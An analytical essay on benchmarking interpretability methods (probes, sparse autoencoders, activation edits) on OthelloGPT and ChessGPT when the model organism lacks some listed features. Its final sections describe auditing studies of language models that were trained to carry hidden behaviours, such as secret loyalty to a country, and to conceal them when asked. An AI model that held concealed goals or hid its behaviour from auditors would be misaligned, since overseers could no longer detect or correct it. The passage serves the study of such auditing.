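A probe gives direct evidence about a particular feature, but high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the feature. The probe is trained on labels and can predict the feature from anything that correlates with it. Vafa and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that when several descriptions of the state are readable from the activations, a probe can't reveal which one the network uses. Low accuracy is at least as ambiguous, because the feature could be absent, non-linear, weakly represented or in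 a different layer, or the probe could have had too few examples of a rare property.

Controls help interpret high probe scores. In a control task, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels that the network has no reason to encode and measures its accuracy. Baldwin ran a similar test in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, using Othello games in which each player preferred one corner of the board and chose the available move nearest to it 80% of the time. A network trained on these games clearly learned the bias, and a linear probe identified which of the four corners the player preferred with 99% accuracy.

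Baldwin then trained the same probe on a network that had learned only from unbiased games, and the probe reached 93%. A "preferred corner" feature would not have helped that network, but the network did encode the board, and a player who prefers a corner leaves more discs near it. So most of the 99% accuracy can be explained without a feature for the preference. Baldwin treats the remaining six-point gap as suggestive evidence that the first network encodes the preference.

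A more drastic option is a random-weight control, which runs the test on an untrained copy of the network. Any success then comes from the input, the architecture or the probe itself. This catches features that are easy to guess from the text. It is less likely to catch the problem in Baldwin's experiment, because an untrained network doesn't represent the board, from which the preference could be read. A better control for a high-level feature is a trained network that lacks only that feature, which researchers usually have to train specially.

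Karvonen and colleagues guarded against another shortcut by leaving out pieces still on their starting squares. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so much of the board can be guessed from the length of the transcript alone. They tested the effect of leaving these pieces out on an autoencoder from the first layer of the chess network, where probes find very little board information. Its score for reconstructing the board was 0.01 without the starting pieces and 0.52 with them.

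### What an edit adds

If a network uses a feature, changing the feature should change what the network does. Baldwin tested this in OthelloGPT, using the weights of a linear probe as a direction for each possible state of each square. Baldwin added a scaled copy of the relevant direction to the activations after one layer and let the later layers run as usual. In one example, which flipped two discs at layer 4, the network stopped predicting the moves that the change had made illegal and gave the newly legal moves about the same probability as the other legal moves. If the probe had only found a correlation, there would be no reason to expect this result.

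Baldwin also took the board from a different game, used the probe's weights in reverse to calculate a complete activation vector for it, and overwrote the network's own vector with the result. The later layers mostly predicted legal moves for the substituted board, which suggests that the features on the list include most of what those layers need. Over roughly 28,000 such edits, the results were cleanest at layers 4 and 5, whereas the probes were most accurate at layer 6. Choosing the layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have missed the layers where these edits work best.

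The effects of an edit can also be ambiguous. In one position, an edit to flip the disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but it also flipped the probe's reading of B2, and the network then wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The directions for the two squares overlap, and Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network itself mixes up the squares or the probe had learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

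The corner preference was harder to edit than the board. Baldwin could change the network's top-ranked move but could never completely remove the old preference, and even the partial change required intervening on several layers. The edit also disturbed the network's representation of the board, which then recovered over the following layers. The network may have no separate feature for the preference, or it may have one that the probe's direction matched poorly. We can't tell which from a failed edit, because the edit may have used the wrong direction, layer or strength.

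A successful edit is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that moving activations along a direction is enough to produce the effect. The network may normally produce that effect in a different way, and a large change may work by activating something else downstream. For some features, nobody has yet tried an edit. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on layer 5 of OthelloGPT can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones (on an occupied square, without trapping any discs, or out of turn), but they left for later work whether changing the activations would make the model break those rules.

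### Testing one interpretability method with another

Tan would find M by filtering the candidate features with probes and attribution patching. Both are interpretability methods, and if we don't yet trust such methods, it is odd to use two of them to set the ground truth for testing a third.

How much this matters depends on the method under test. For a new kind of linear probe, the test would be almost completely circular, because any feature that linear probes can't read would be missing from the answer key, and failing to find it could never count as an error. This is less of a problem for sparse autoencoders. Probes are trained with labels and autoencoders aren't, so they can fail for different reasons, and when a probe easily reads a feature that no autoencoder column matches, the mismatch needs an explanation. But both methods assume that features are directions. If ChessGPT encodes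 pins in some curved or conditional way, the probe and the autoencoder will both miss them, so pins will be absent from M and the benchmark will record no error.

Edits add a check on behaviour, which a probe can't pass just by fitting labels, but the circularity remains because researchers usually get the direction to edit from a probe. Karvonen's account of the study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, combines this check with other evidence. Linear probes recover over 99% of the board, edits along the probes' directions change the predictions accurately, and there are so many possible games that a network could plausibly predict legal moves this well only by tracking the board. Karvonen calls this a reasonable assumption but admits there is no strong guarantee.

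Karvonen also found that the amount of board information follows the same trend across layers for probes, autoencoders and individual neurons, and takes this as a sign that the trend reflects something real. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three comparisons use the same list of board properties, so they could agree perfectly and still miss any feature not on the list.

### Chess and Othello with an approximate answer key

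Karvonen and colleagues used probes, autoencoders and an untrained control for both Othello and chess. Their two transformers, OthelloGPT and ChessGPT, each had eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. OthelloGPT learned from 20 million random games and ChessGPT from 16 million human games, and ChessGPT predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on layer 6 of each model.

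Their coverage score asks how well the single best column detects each listed property. Let $z_i(x)$ be the coefficient of column $i$ on activation $x$, and $z_i^{\max}$ the largest value it takes in the data. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 0.9, the column counts as "on" when

$$z_i(x) > t \cdot z_i^{\max}.$$

This turns each column into a yes-or-no detector $\phi_{i,t}$, and coverage over the listed features $T$ is

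$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{g \in T}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Coverage is low if an autoencoder splits a feature between several columns, so the researchers added a reconstruction score that combines columns. Using 1,000 games, they found the reliable columns for each property, meaning those for which the property was present at least 95% of the time the column was on. On 1,000 different games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its reliable columns was on, and calculated the F1 of the resulting board. In the four-point example with X and Y, the columns for "X without Y" and "X with Y" are both reliable for X, so together they detect it perfectly.

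| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These numbers partly settle the argument over Huben's Othello report, where it was unclear whether autoencoders had lost information about the board or spread it across many columns. Reconstruction is far higher than coverage in both games, so the autoencoders keep much of this information, in columns such as one for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3". Some of it still seems to be missing, since the probes do better.

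The researchers built the two scores to compare ways of training autoencoders, including their own, *p*-annealing. This technique gradually replaces the usual penalty on the size of the coefficients with one closer to a count of the active columns. It did about as well on coverage as a gated autoencoder, which takes more compute to train. Autoencoders with 8,192 columns scored higher than those with 4,096, a difference that didn't show up in the standard measures of sparsity and fidelity.

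Their appendix gives the chess results for each property, for the trained network and for an untrained copy. In each pair below, the trained network's score comes first.

| Property | Linear probe F1 | Autoencoder coverage | Autoencoder reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Can give check | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
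| Has a queen | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.74 |
| May castle | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.75 |
| May castle kingside | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.75 |
| May castle queenside | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.75 |
| Fork | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.38 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
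| Can capture en passant | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.00 |
| Ambiguous moves | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Threatened squares | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Legal moves | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.36 |
| Pieces on squares | 0.98 / 0.26 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.01 |

Six of the 15 probe scores for the trained network are below 0.95, including 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins. Karvonen and colleagues write that this suggests ChessGPT doesn't represent those properties linearly, and that more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. An autoencoder's score of 0.38 for forks may therefore mean that the autoencoder failed, or that it recovered most of a fork feature that was never very clear in the network.

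Dividing the autoencoder's coverage by the probe's score adjusts for what a probe can't recover either, but the resulting ratio isn't a share of M. The ratio is 0.38/0.68, or 56%, for forks and 0.41/0.98, or 42%, for pieces on squares, whereas the raw scores put forks slightly behind. A probe F1 of 0.68 doesn't show that 68% of a feature is present. The low probe score may also reflect a non-linear encoding, in which case the feature belongs in M and the division hides part of the autoencoder's failure to find it.

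The probe's score is also not an upper limit on coverage. On the untrained network, "can give check" has a coverage of 0.52 and a probe score of 0.19, so the ratio would be 274%. The likely reason is that coverage uses whichever column and threshold give the best F1, while a probe trained to predict labels can be right most of the time on an uncommon property by nearly always predicting "no", which gives an F1 close to zero.

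The two sets of chess results are also inconsistent. For pieces on squares, the summary gives the best coverage as 0.48 and the best reconstruction as 0.85, while the breakdown by property gives 0.41 and 0.67. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The untrained and probe scores are the same in both places, so a change in the scoring rule is unlikely. Perhaps the summary uses a larger or later set of autoencoders. With the higher coverage, the corrected figure for pieces on squares would be 49% instead of 42%.

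### How much a score is worth above the floor

"Can give check" has a coverage of 0.54 on the trained network and 0.52 on the untrained one. The difference of 0.02 seems almost negligible, although 0.54 would look like a moderate success without the untrained network as a control.

When a property is common, a detector can earn a respectable F1 without detecting anything. Suppose the property holds in a fraction *p* of positions, and a column is on all the time. It catches every case, so its recall is 1, and it is right a fraction *p* of the time, so

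$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

If a player could give check in about 35% of positions, the always-on column would show 0.52. For a property that holds in 90% of positions, it would show 0.95. This may explain most of the score for "has a queen", where even the untrained network reaches 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues also note that some properties correlate with the move number or with surface patterns in the text, such as the "0-0" that records castling in a transcript.

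Subtracting the untrained score changes some results a lot. For "can give check", the trained autoencoder covers (0.54 − 0.52)/(0.93 − 0.52), or about 5%, of the distance from the control to the probe, compared with 58% for the simple ratio. The result for forks only falls from 56% to 51%, because the untrained score for forks is low. Neither calculation measures M, but subtracting the untrained score makes it less likely that an autoencoder gets credit for the base rate.

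The untrained score and the always-on score are both worth reporting because they are different baselines. In Othello the board fills up steadily from four discs, so if the test positions are spread evenly over a game, each player holds a little over a quarter of the squares on average. By the formula, an always-on column would then score about 0.4. The untrained network's autoencoders scored only 0.27, presumably because the sparsity penalty discourages columns that are always on. The trained network's 0.52 is therefore well above the untrained control but not very far above a detector that ignores the board.

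Even the perfect score for "in check" is ambiguous, because chess transcripts mark a checking move with a plus sign. In ordinary games, "White is in check" and "the last move had a plus sign" are true together, so no score on those games can show which one a column detects. Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, separated the two by deleting the plus sign, which leaves the board position unchanged. Without the sign, 30 columns that the original metrics had picked out as detectors of check almost never fired.

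The network still had a fair amount of information about the check. Its probability of a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%, a smaller drop than Kutasov and Steinberg would expect if it had ignored the check altogether. When they cut transcripts off just before a plus sign, it predicted the sign about 97% of the time, so it can detect a check from the moves alone.

When Kutasov and Steinberg artificially switched on the 30 columns, the network became much more likely to move the king, as a player in check would. The columns would therefore pass an editing test, and the untrained control, where the probe scored zero, doesn't reveal a problem either. But the network seems to have another source of information about check that the columns don't capture. This finding is tentative because the project took five days, Kutasov and Steinberg warn that there may be bugs, and a transcript with a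 missing plus sign is unlike the games in the training data. If it holds up, a coverage of 1.00 overstates how much of the network's information about check the autoencoder recovered.

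## Whether methods can still be ranked when features are missing

Tan argues that relative error can still rank methods when absolute error is unusable, because the missing features affect all methods equally. This assumes that features the organism doesn't represent add the same amount to every method's error. If they do, the method with the lower error on an incomplete organism recovers more of what the organism represents.

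### Why the missing features should cancel

The argument becomes a short proof if we add an assumption that Tan leaves unstated, namely that a method recovers a listed feature only if the model represents it. Suppose also that M contains only listed features. If a listed feature is absent from R, then either the model doesn't represent it, or the model does and the method missed it. A method's error, the share of the list it fails to recover, is therefore

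$$\frac{|T\setminus R|}{|T|}=\frac{|T\setminus M|}{|T|}+\frac{|M\setminus R|}{|T|}.$$

The term $|T\setminus M|/|T|$ depends only on the organism and the list, so it is the same for every method tested on them and cancels when we subtract one method's error from another's.

Suppose the list has 100 features and the organism represents 60 of them. Method A recovers 45 and method B recovers 30.

| | Against the 100 listed features | Against the 60 represented features |
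|---|---|---|
| Recall of A | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Recall of B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Difference in recall | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of recalls, A to B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error of A | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Error of B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of errors, B to A | 1.27 | 2 |

A researcher who could see only the middle column would still rank A first and know that it recovers 1.5 times as many features as B, since the ratio 45/30 doesn't depend on how many features the organism represents. But the difference in recall would be only |M|/|T|, or 0.6, times its correct value. If the organism represented 80 of the features and each method recovered the same share as before, the difference would rise to 0.20 without either method improving.

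The ratio of errors is wrong. Among the features that could be found, B misses twice as many as A, but the 40 missing features add equally to both errors, so B looks only 1.27 times as bad. "Relative error" normally means a ratio of errors, so Tan's claim is true only if it refers to the order of the methods or the difference between their errors.

Medical researchers use similar reasoning to compare screening tests. A screening test's recall, called its sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects. In a large trial, each participant randomly receives one of two tests, and usually only those who test positive get a definitive examination, which tends to be invasive and expensive. Nobody knows how many people with the disease tested negative, so researchers can't calculate either test's sensitivity. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de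 Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that they can still estimate the ratio of the two sensitivities if the disease is equally common in both groups. If the groups are also the same size, the estimate is the number of cases one test detects divided by the number the other detects. If those numbers are 45 and 30, the estimate is 1.5 whether 60 or 600 people in each group have the disease.

The estimate is biased if the groups differ. Van de Ven and colleagues reanalysed a cervical screening trial in which some women collected their own samples and others had a health worker do it. More women dropped out of the second group, and those who dropped out may have had a higher risk of disease because they had skipped screening before. That would leave fewer cases to find in that group and make the test on samples taken by health workers look less sensitive than it is. A benchmark would have the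 same problem if researchers tested each method on a different organism or different layers of one organism. When researchers apply both methods to the same activations, M is the same for both and the problem doesn't arise.

But the screening trial counts a positive result as a detected case only after the definitive examination confirms the disease. A feature benchmark lacks this safeguard, because it credits a method with a listed feature whenever something in the method's output matches that feature, without checking that the model represents it.

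### Credit for features the model lacks

Suppose a third method, C, recovers 40 of the 60 represented features and also gets credit for 15 of the 40 features that the model lacks. C scores 0.55 and A scores 0.45, but C is worse at the task because it recovers 67% of the features the model represents, while A recovers 75%. The missing features add 0.40 to A's error and only 0.25 to C's, so they no longer cancel when the two methods are compared.

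False credit of this kind can come from correlation. A chess network might have no feature for pins but have one for crowded middlegame positions, where pins are common. A lenient scoring rule will count the crowded-position feature as recovering "there is a pin". In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, an autoencoder scored 0.52 for "can give check" even on an untrained network.

Methods would still be ranked correctly if they all received the same amount of false credit. This is unlikely when some methods are more flexible than others, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes an extreme case. It examines a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers learn a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate variables, then use it to change a variable inside the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm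 predicts. The paper proves that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. In its experiments, the test gave nearly perfect scores even on randomly initialised networks, and the learned maps still worked on new data.

A benchmark that accepted such maps would give the most flexible method a nearly perfect score on a network that had learned nothing. A sparse autoencoder would score much lower on the same network and rank below it, even though the low score would be correct.

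Defending the flexible method on the grounds that the information really is in the activations gives the two methods different definitions of "represents". M is then large for the flexible method and small for the autoencoder, so the error from missing features isn't the same for both, and the argument for comparing them still fails. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the features in question are linear. Otherwise, researchers may have to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map.

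Tan's own filter would help with method C. If probes and attribution patching correctly removed the 40 missing features from the list, C would score 40 out of 60 and A 45 out of 60, which is the right order. So the filter is useful even if we want only a ranking. How well it works depends on the probes, since a method could get false credit for any missing feature they wrongly leave on the list.

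### Partial scores

So far, each feature has counted as either recovered or missed. Many benchmarks, including the coverage score of Karvonen and colleagues, give partial scores instead. With partial scores, the earlier sum, in which the missing features cancelled, is exact only if every missing feature scores zero.

Let *m* be the share of listed features that the model represents. Let *r* be a method's average score on those features and *f* its average score on the missing ones. Its total score is *mr* + (1 − *m*)*f*, so the difference between methods A and C is

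$$S_A-S_C = m\,(r_A-r_C)+(1-m)\,(f_A-f_C).$$

We want to know the sign of $r_A-r_C$, but a benchmark on an incomplete organism measures $S_A-S_C$. Tan's argument holds only if the last term is zero. In the example, A scores 0.083 higher on the represented features and C scores 0.375 higher on the missing ones. The difference in total score is 0.6 × 0.083 − 0.4 × 0.375, or −0.10, so C scores higher overall.

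The ranking also depends on the weights. If the organism had represented 90% of the list and these averages had stayed the same, A would have won by about 0.04. The order changes at about 82%. Missing features may therefore leave a ranking unchanged when there are only a few and reverse it when there are many.

Partial scores can reverse a ranking even when no method appears to make a false recovery. Suppose method A has an average F1 of 0.75 on the represented features and 0.10 on the missing ones, for an overall average of 0.49. Method D averages 0.70 and 0.25, for an overall average of 0.52. Few people would call an F1 of 0.25 a recovery, but D's higher average over the 40 missing features is enough to put it ahead.

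The value of *f* can vary between methods for ordinary reasons. A method whose columns fire more often may score higher on common properties that the model lacks, as an always-on column does. Dictionary size could also matter, because a larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match. This may explain some of the higher coverage that Karvonen and colleagues found with larger autoencoders. An untrained control at each size would show how much.

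Subtracting each method's score on an untrained network should remove some of this advantage, but not the part that comes from predicting a missing feature from learned ones, as Baldwin's probe did with the preferred corner in Othello.

The ranking of methods also depends on how a benchmark combines partial recoveries, even if the organism represents every true feature. Suppose one method detects every feature with an F1 of 0.75, while another detects half of them perfectly and the rest with an F1 of 0.4. The first method has the higher average F1, 0.75 to 0.70. If the benchmark counts only features with an F1 of at least 0.8, the second method ranks higher because it recovers half of the features and the first recovers none.

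Something similar happens with real autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared several designs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the activations from the first few columns alone as well as from the full set, were best at recovering the features but poor at reconstruction. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose columns one at a time to best fit what is still unexplained, improved reconstruction by exploiting the interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features. A researcher ranking the two designs by reconstruction would have preferred matching pursuit, which was worse at finding features, even though no feature was missing from the data.

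### Real features that nobody listed

The proof also assumed that M contains only listed features, which is unlikely for any real network. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their autoencoders' features were surface properties of the transcript, such as the presence of a particular character. ChessGPT reads text, so it may well represent these properties, but they aren't on the list.

A score based on recall ignores such extras. A score that also penalises false positives can put the methods in the wrong order. Suppose the model represents 60 unlisted features as well as the 60 listed ones. Method A recovers 45 listed features and all 60 unlisted ones, while B recovers 30 listed features and nothing else. If we calculate F1 for the whole set of recovered features, treating anything off the list as an error, the scores are

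$$F_1(A)=\frac{2\times45}{105+100}=0.44,\qquad F_1(B)=\frac{2\times30}{30+100}=0.46.$$

Method B scores higher, even though method A recovered more listed features and made no mistakes. If the list included the 60 unlisted features, A would score 0.79 and B 0.32.

Biologists face this problem when they test programs that predict what genes do. Databases of known gene functions are incomplete, so a prediction that isn't in the database may be wrong, or it may be correct but not yet recorded. *Standardized genome-wide function prediction enables comparative functional genomics* notes that researchers can't tell the two apart, and *Phylogenetic Profiling* warns that counting every unrecorded prediction as a false positive gives biased results.

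Looking only at relative performance does not always help either. *Finding function* tested commonly used genomic data sets against two standard references, the biological-process part of the Gene Ontology and the KEGG collection of pathways, and found that the data sets' relative performance differed strikingly between the two. The references may record different kinds of relationship between genes, or they may cover different proteins. Likewise, a list of single squares and a list of chess tactics could favour different interpretability methods.

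When one test detects more cases than another but also raises more false alarms, medical researchers sometimes report the number of extra false positives per extra true positive. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* points out that this ratio depends on how common the disease is, so it applies only to the population in the study. In the example above, A reports 60 more unlisted features than B and 15 more listed ones, a ratio of four to one. That ratio would change with a different list or a more complete organism, unlike the ratio of recalls in the original example.

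Evidence from search engines is more favourable to Tan. To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each query. They can't read every document in a large collection, so they pool the top results from many systems, have people judge those, and treat all other documents as irrelevant. According to slides from NIST, the US standards institute, recall is unknowable under these conditions, but the purpose of the tests is to compare systems, which requires only relative scores.

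Two studies checked whether the unjudged documents were a problem in TREC, NIST's series of search evaluations. According to TREC's *Incompleteness*, the studies found additional relevant documents, but these were spread roughly evenly across the systems, and systems that hadn't contributed to the pool weren't at a disadvantage. So the assumption of equal effects can be approximately true in practice. TREC's *Relevance Judgments* concludes that it is more important for the judgments to be unbiased than complete.

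The pool is probably fair partly because many systems contribute to it. A list written by chess experts lacks this protection and may favour whichever method finds features that people already have names for. Interpretability researchers could instead collect candidate features from several methods, test each one on the organism, and add the successful ones to the list. The list would then depend less on what its writers had thought of, though it could still miss features that none of the methods finds.

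### When the missing features are the hard ones

Even if none of these problems arises and the benchmark correctly shows which method recovers more of the represented features, we may still want to know which method would do better on a complete model.

In a hypothetical case, 50 of the 100 listed features are easy and 50 are hard. The organism represents all the easy ones but only ten of the hard ones. Method A recovers 90% of the easy features and 10% of the hard ones, while method B recovers 60% and 80%.

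| | Easy features | Hard features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, incomplete organism | 45 of 50 | 1 of 10 | 46 |
| B, incomplete organism | 30 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 38 |
| A, complete model | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 |
| B, complete model | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70 |

A recovers more features than B on the organism (46 to 38) but fewer on the complete model (50 to 70). The missing features add 40 to each method's error count, so both of Tan's premises are true and the ranking is correct for the organism. The ranking doesn't hold for the complete model because all 40 missing features are hard, and B is much better at hard features. If the organism had represented 22 or more of the hard features, B would have ranked first on it too. B would also have ranked first if the 40 missing features had been a fair sample of the list, with 20 easy and 20 hard. A would then have recovered 30 features and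 B 42, the same ratio as on the complete model.

Missing features probably aren't a fair sample of the true features. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues dropped the least important features first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that a network can represent some features more strongly than others even when it has learned them all perfectly. They trained small networks to output two properties of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy property explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

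When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard property before the easy one, the imbalance was smaller but persisted. They found a similar bias across several architectures and tasks, but warn that some combinations weaken or reverse it.

Neither property was missing from those networks. But a probe with a fixed threshold may be more likely to reject a feature that explains little of the variation, and an autoencoder loses little reconstruction accuracy by ignoring it. Such features would then be missing from M more often, and harder to recover when they are represented. The chess results fit this pattern, since forks and pins had low probe scores and low autoencoder coverage, but with so few properties this could be a coincidence.

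The order can reverse only if the methods also differ in which features they find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a mild example. In one of its experiments on artificial activations, each of the 3,200 known features appeared in anywhere from about three in a million samples to about six in a hundred. The TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest columns on each input, recovered 43% of the features, while the Matryoshka autoencoder and two other designs recovered 7 to 9%. All four found mostly the most frequent features, but the Matryoshka autoencoder found slightly more features of moderate frequency and missed some of the most frequent ones.

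The Matryoshka autoencoder would therefore look worse against the other two low-scoring designs if the organism represented only the most frequent features than if it represented the whole range. TopK's lead is large, so a modest change in the mix of features would be less likely to affect it.

Doctors call the medical version of this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. The test will look better there than it would in the wider community, because nearly all the pregnant women at the clinic are well past the earliest stage. In another illustration, a test for a bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in a hospital study and 72% in the general population. They recommend evaluating a test on the population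 it is meant for and reporting how severe the disease was in the people studied. A change in sensitivity doesn't necessarily change which of two tests is better, but it can if one is much worse than the other at detecting mild cases.

Reporting recall separately for each kind of feature is the interpretability equivalent of reporting severity. In the example, this would show that A does better on easy features and B on hard ones. We could then estimate the result for a complete model by applying each method's recall on the ten represented hard features to all 50 hard features. That gives 50 for A and 70 for B, which is correct in this case.

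Ten is a small sample, though, and the hard features that an organism learns may be the easiest of the hard ones. B needs to lead by only 30 percentage points on hard features to win on the complete model, and it leads by 70 here, so the estimate has some room for error. If the organism represents no hard features at all, the benchmark provides no evidence about them, so we can't make this adjustment.

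### When a ranking holds

A ranking of method A above method B is valid for a particular organism under these conditions:

1. Both methods read the same activations, and researchers score them against the same list by the same rule.
2. A's lead on the represented features outweighs any lead B has on the missing ones. In the earlier notation, $m(r_A-r_B)$ must be greater than $(1-m)(f_B-f_A)$.
3. The score doesn't penalise a method for recovering represented features that nobody listed, or both methods recover about equally many of them.
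4. The difference between the scores is larger than the variation from one random seed to another.

The last condition matters because the differences between new autoencoder designs are often small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested how repeatable several benchmarks for language-model autoencoders are by running each one five times on the same autoencoder. On the most repeatable measures, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs was reliable. On one version of the targeted probe perturbation measure, the difference had to be at least 0.083, when the average score was only 0.094.

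The random seed used in training adds more variation. The same paper compared four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoder designs, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the designs with any confidence, and on several of the others each seed gave a different best design. These benchmarks have no list of true features, so the figures don't carry over directly to chess or Othello. Still, a researcher who trains each design once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

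An incomplete organism shrinks the difference between two methods' scores, from 0.25 to 0.15 in the first example. Random variation in the number of represented features recovered shrinks by the same factor, so this alone doesn't make the comparison noisier. Missing features do add noise if they receive partial scores, because those scores also vary at random and don't show which method recovers more of M.

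Method A will still rank above method B on a complete model if the missing features are, on average, as hard for each method as the represented ones, or if A is at least as good as B on every kind of feature, including those the organism lacks. A benchmark on a single incomplete organism can't establish either condition. Researchers would have to run the same methods on organisms that lack different features and see whether the order changes.

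## Evidence on whether a model organism affects all methods equally

In a similar experiment, researchers used several kinds of training to give language models the same behaviour, then ran several interpretability methods on each model. If some of these organisms are harder to interpret, but equally so for every method, that supports the premise behind Tan's relative-error argument. If the extra difficulty depends on the method, a ranking of methods from one organism may not hold for another.

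### A behaviour as the answer key

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent uses a set of auditing tools to try to identify each model's hidden behaviour.

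Researchers know a model organism's behaviour and training data but have no list of its features. They therefore count a method as successful if someone using it can name the behaviour, or if its output contains words related to the behaviour.

The analogy with incomplete organisms partly holds, because these studies can test Tan's premise for one shortcoming, how hard the organism is to read. But every organism in them shows the planted behaviour, so a method that finds nothing has missed whatever produces it, whereas a method that finds no pin feature in a chess network without one is correct. Unequal effects in these studies therefore wouldn't prove that missing features affect methods unequally, but they would make it unsafe to assume equal effects.

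### Common shifts and interactions

Suppose the score of method *m* on organism *o* is a sum of three parts:

$$S_{m,o}=a_m+b_o+c_{m,o}$$

Here $a_m$ is how good the method is in general, $b_o$ is how easy the organism is for every method, and $c_{m,o}$ is whatever is peculiar to that method on that organism. Statisticians call the last part an interaction. On a single organism, the difference between methods A and B is

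$$S_{A,o}-S_{B,o}=(a_A-a_B)+(c_{A,o}-c_{B,o}).$$

The common shift $b_o$ cancels, however large it is. Only an interaction can change A's lead, as in these invented scores:

| | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Organism 2, common shift only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Organism 2, mild interaction | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Organism 2, strong interaction | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

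An interaction is necessary but not sufficient for a reversal. If organism 2 halved both scores, A's lead would shrink to 0.10, which counts as an interaction here, but A would still be ahead.

Methods often lack a shared scale, so we can't always compare their scores directly. We can still look for interactions, where the choice of organism affects some methods differently from others, by comparing how the organisms rank under each method. If changing the organism shifted every method's score equally, the ranking would be the same for all methods. If method A scores higher on organism 1 than on organism 2, and method B does the reverse, there must be an interaction. A can still outscore B on both organisms, for example if A scores 0.8 and 0.7 while B scores 0.3 and 0.4.

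### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test. They planted three harmless behaviours in small language models with about a billion parameters: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

Three of their training methods are common ways to modify a finished model. Transcript training teaches the model to imitate conversations that show the behaviour. Document training uses synthetic articles, advertisements and similar texts with the behaviour embedded. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six variants. For the seventh,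 integrated DPO, they repeated a stage of the model's original training with the behaviour worked into less than 2.5% of the examples. This is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted behaviour by accident.

The researchers trained 42 organisms, one for each combination of three behaviours, seven training methods and two base models (OLMo and Gemma). Repeat runs for the cake behaviour and a set of submarine organisms trained on regenerated data bring the total to 61. The researchers also made 96 distilled variants by training a fresh model of the other architecture on an existing model's answers.

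The researchers adjusted the training until the variants showed each behaviour about equally often, because a stronger behaviour would be easier to find. On relevant test prompts, the main OLMo organisms gave false cake facts 23 to 31% of the time, favoured Italian food 9 to 15% of the time and mentioned submarines 75 to 81% of the time. An AI investigator that saw only ordinary outputs could rarely guess the behaviour, except with the document-trained submarine organisms, which the researchers left out of the main results.

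They tested four methods:

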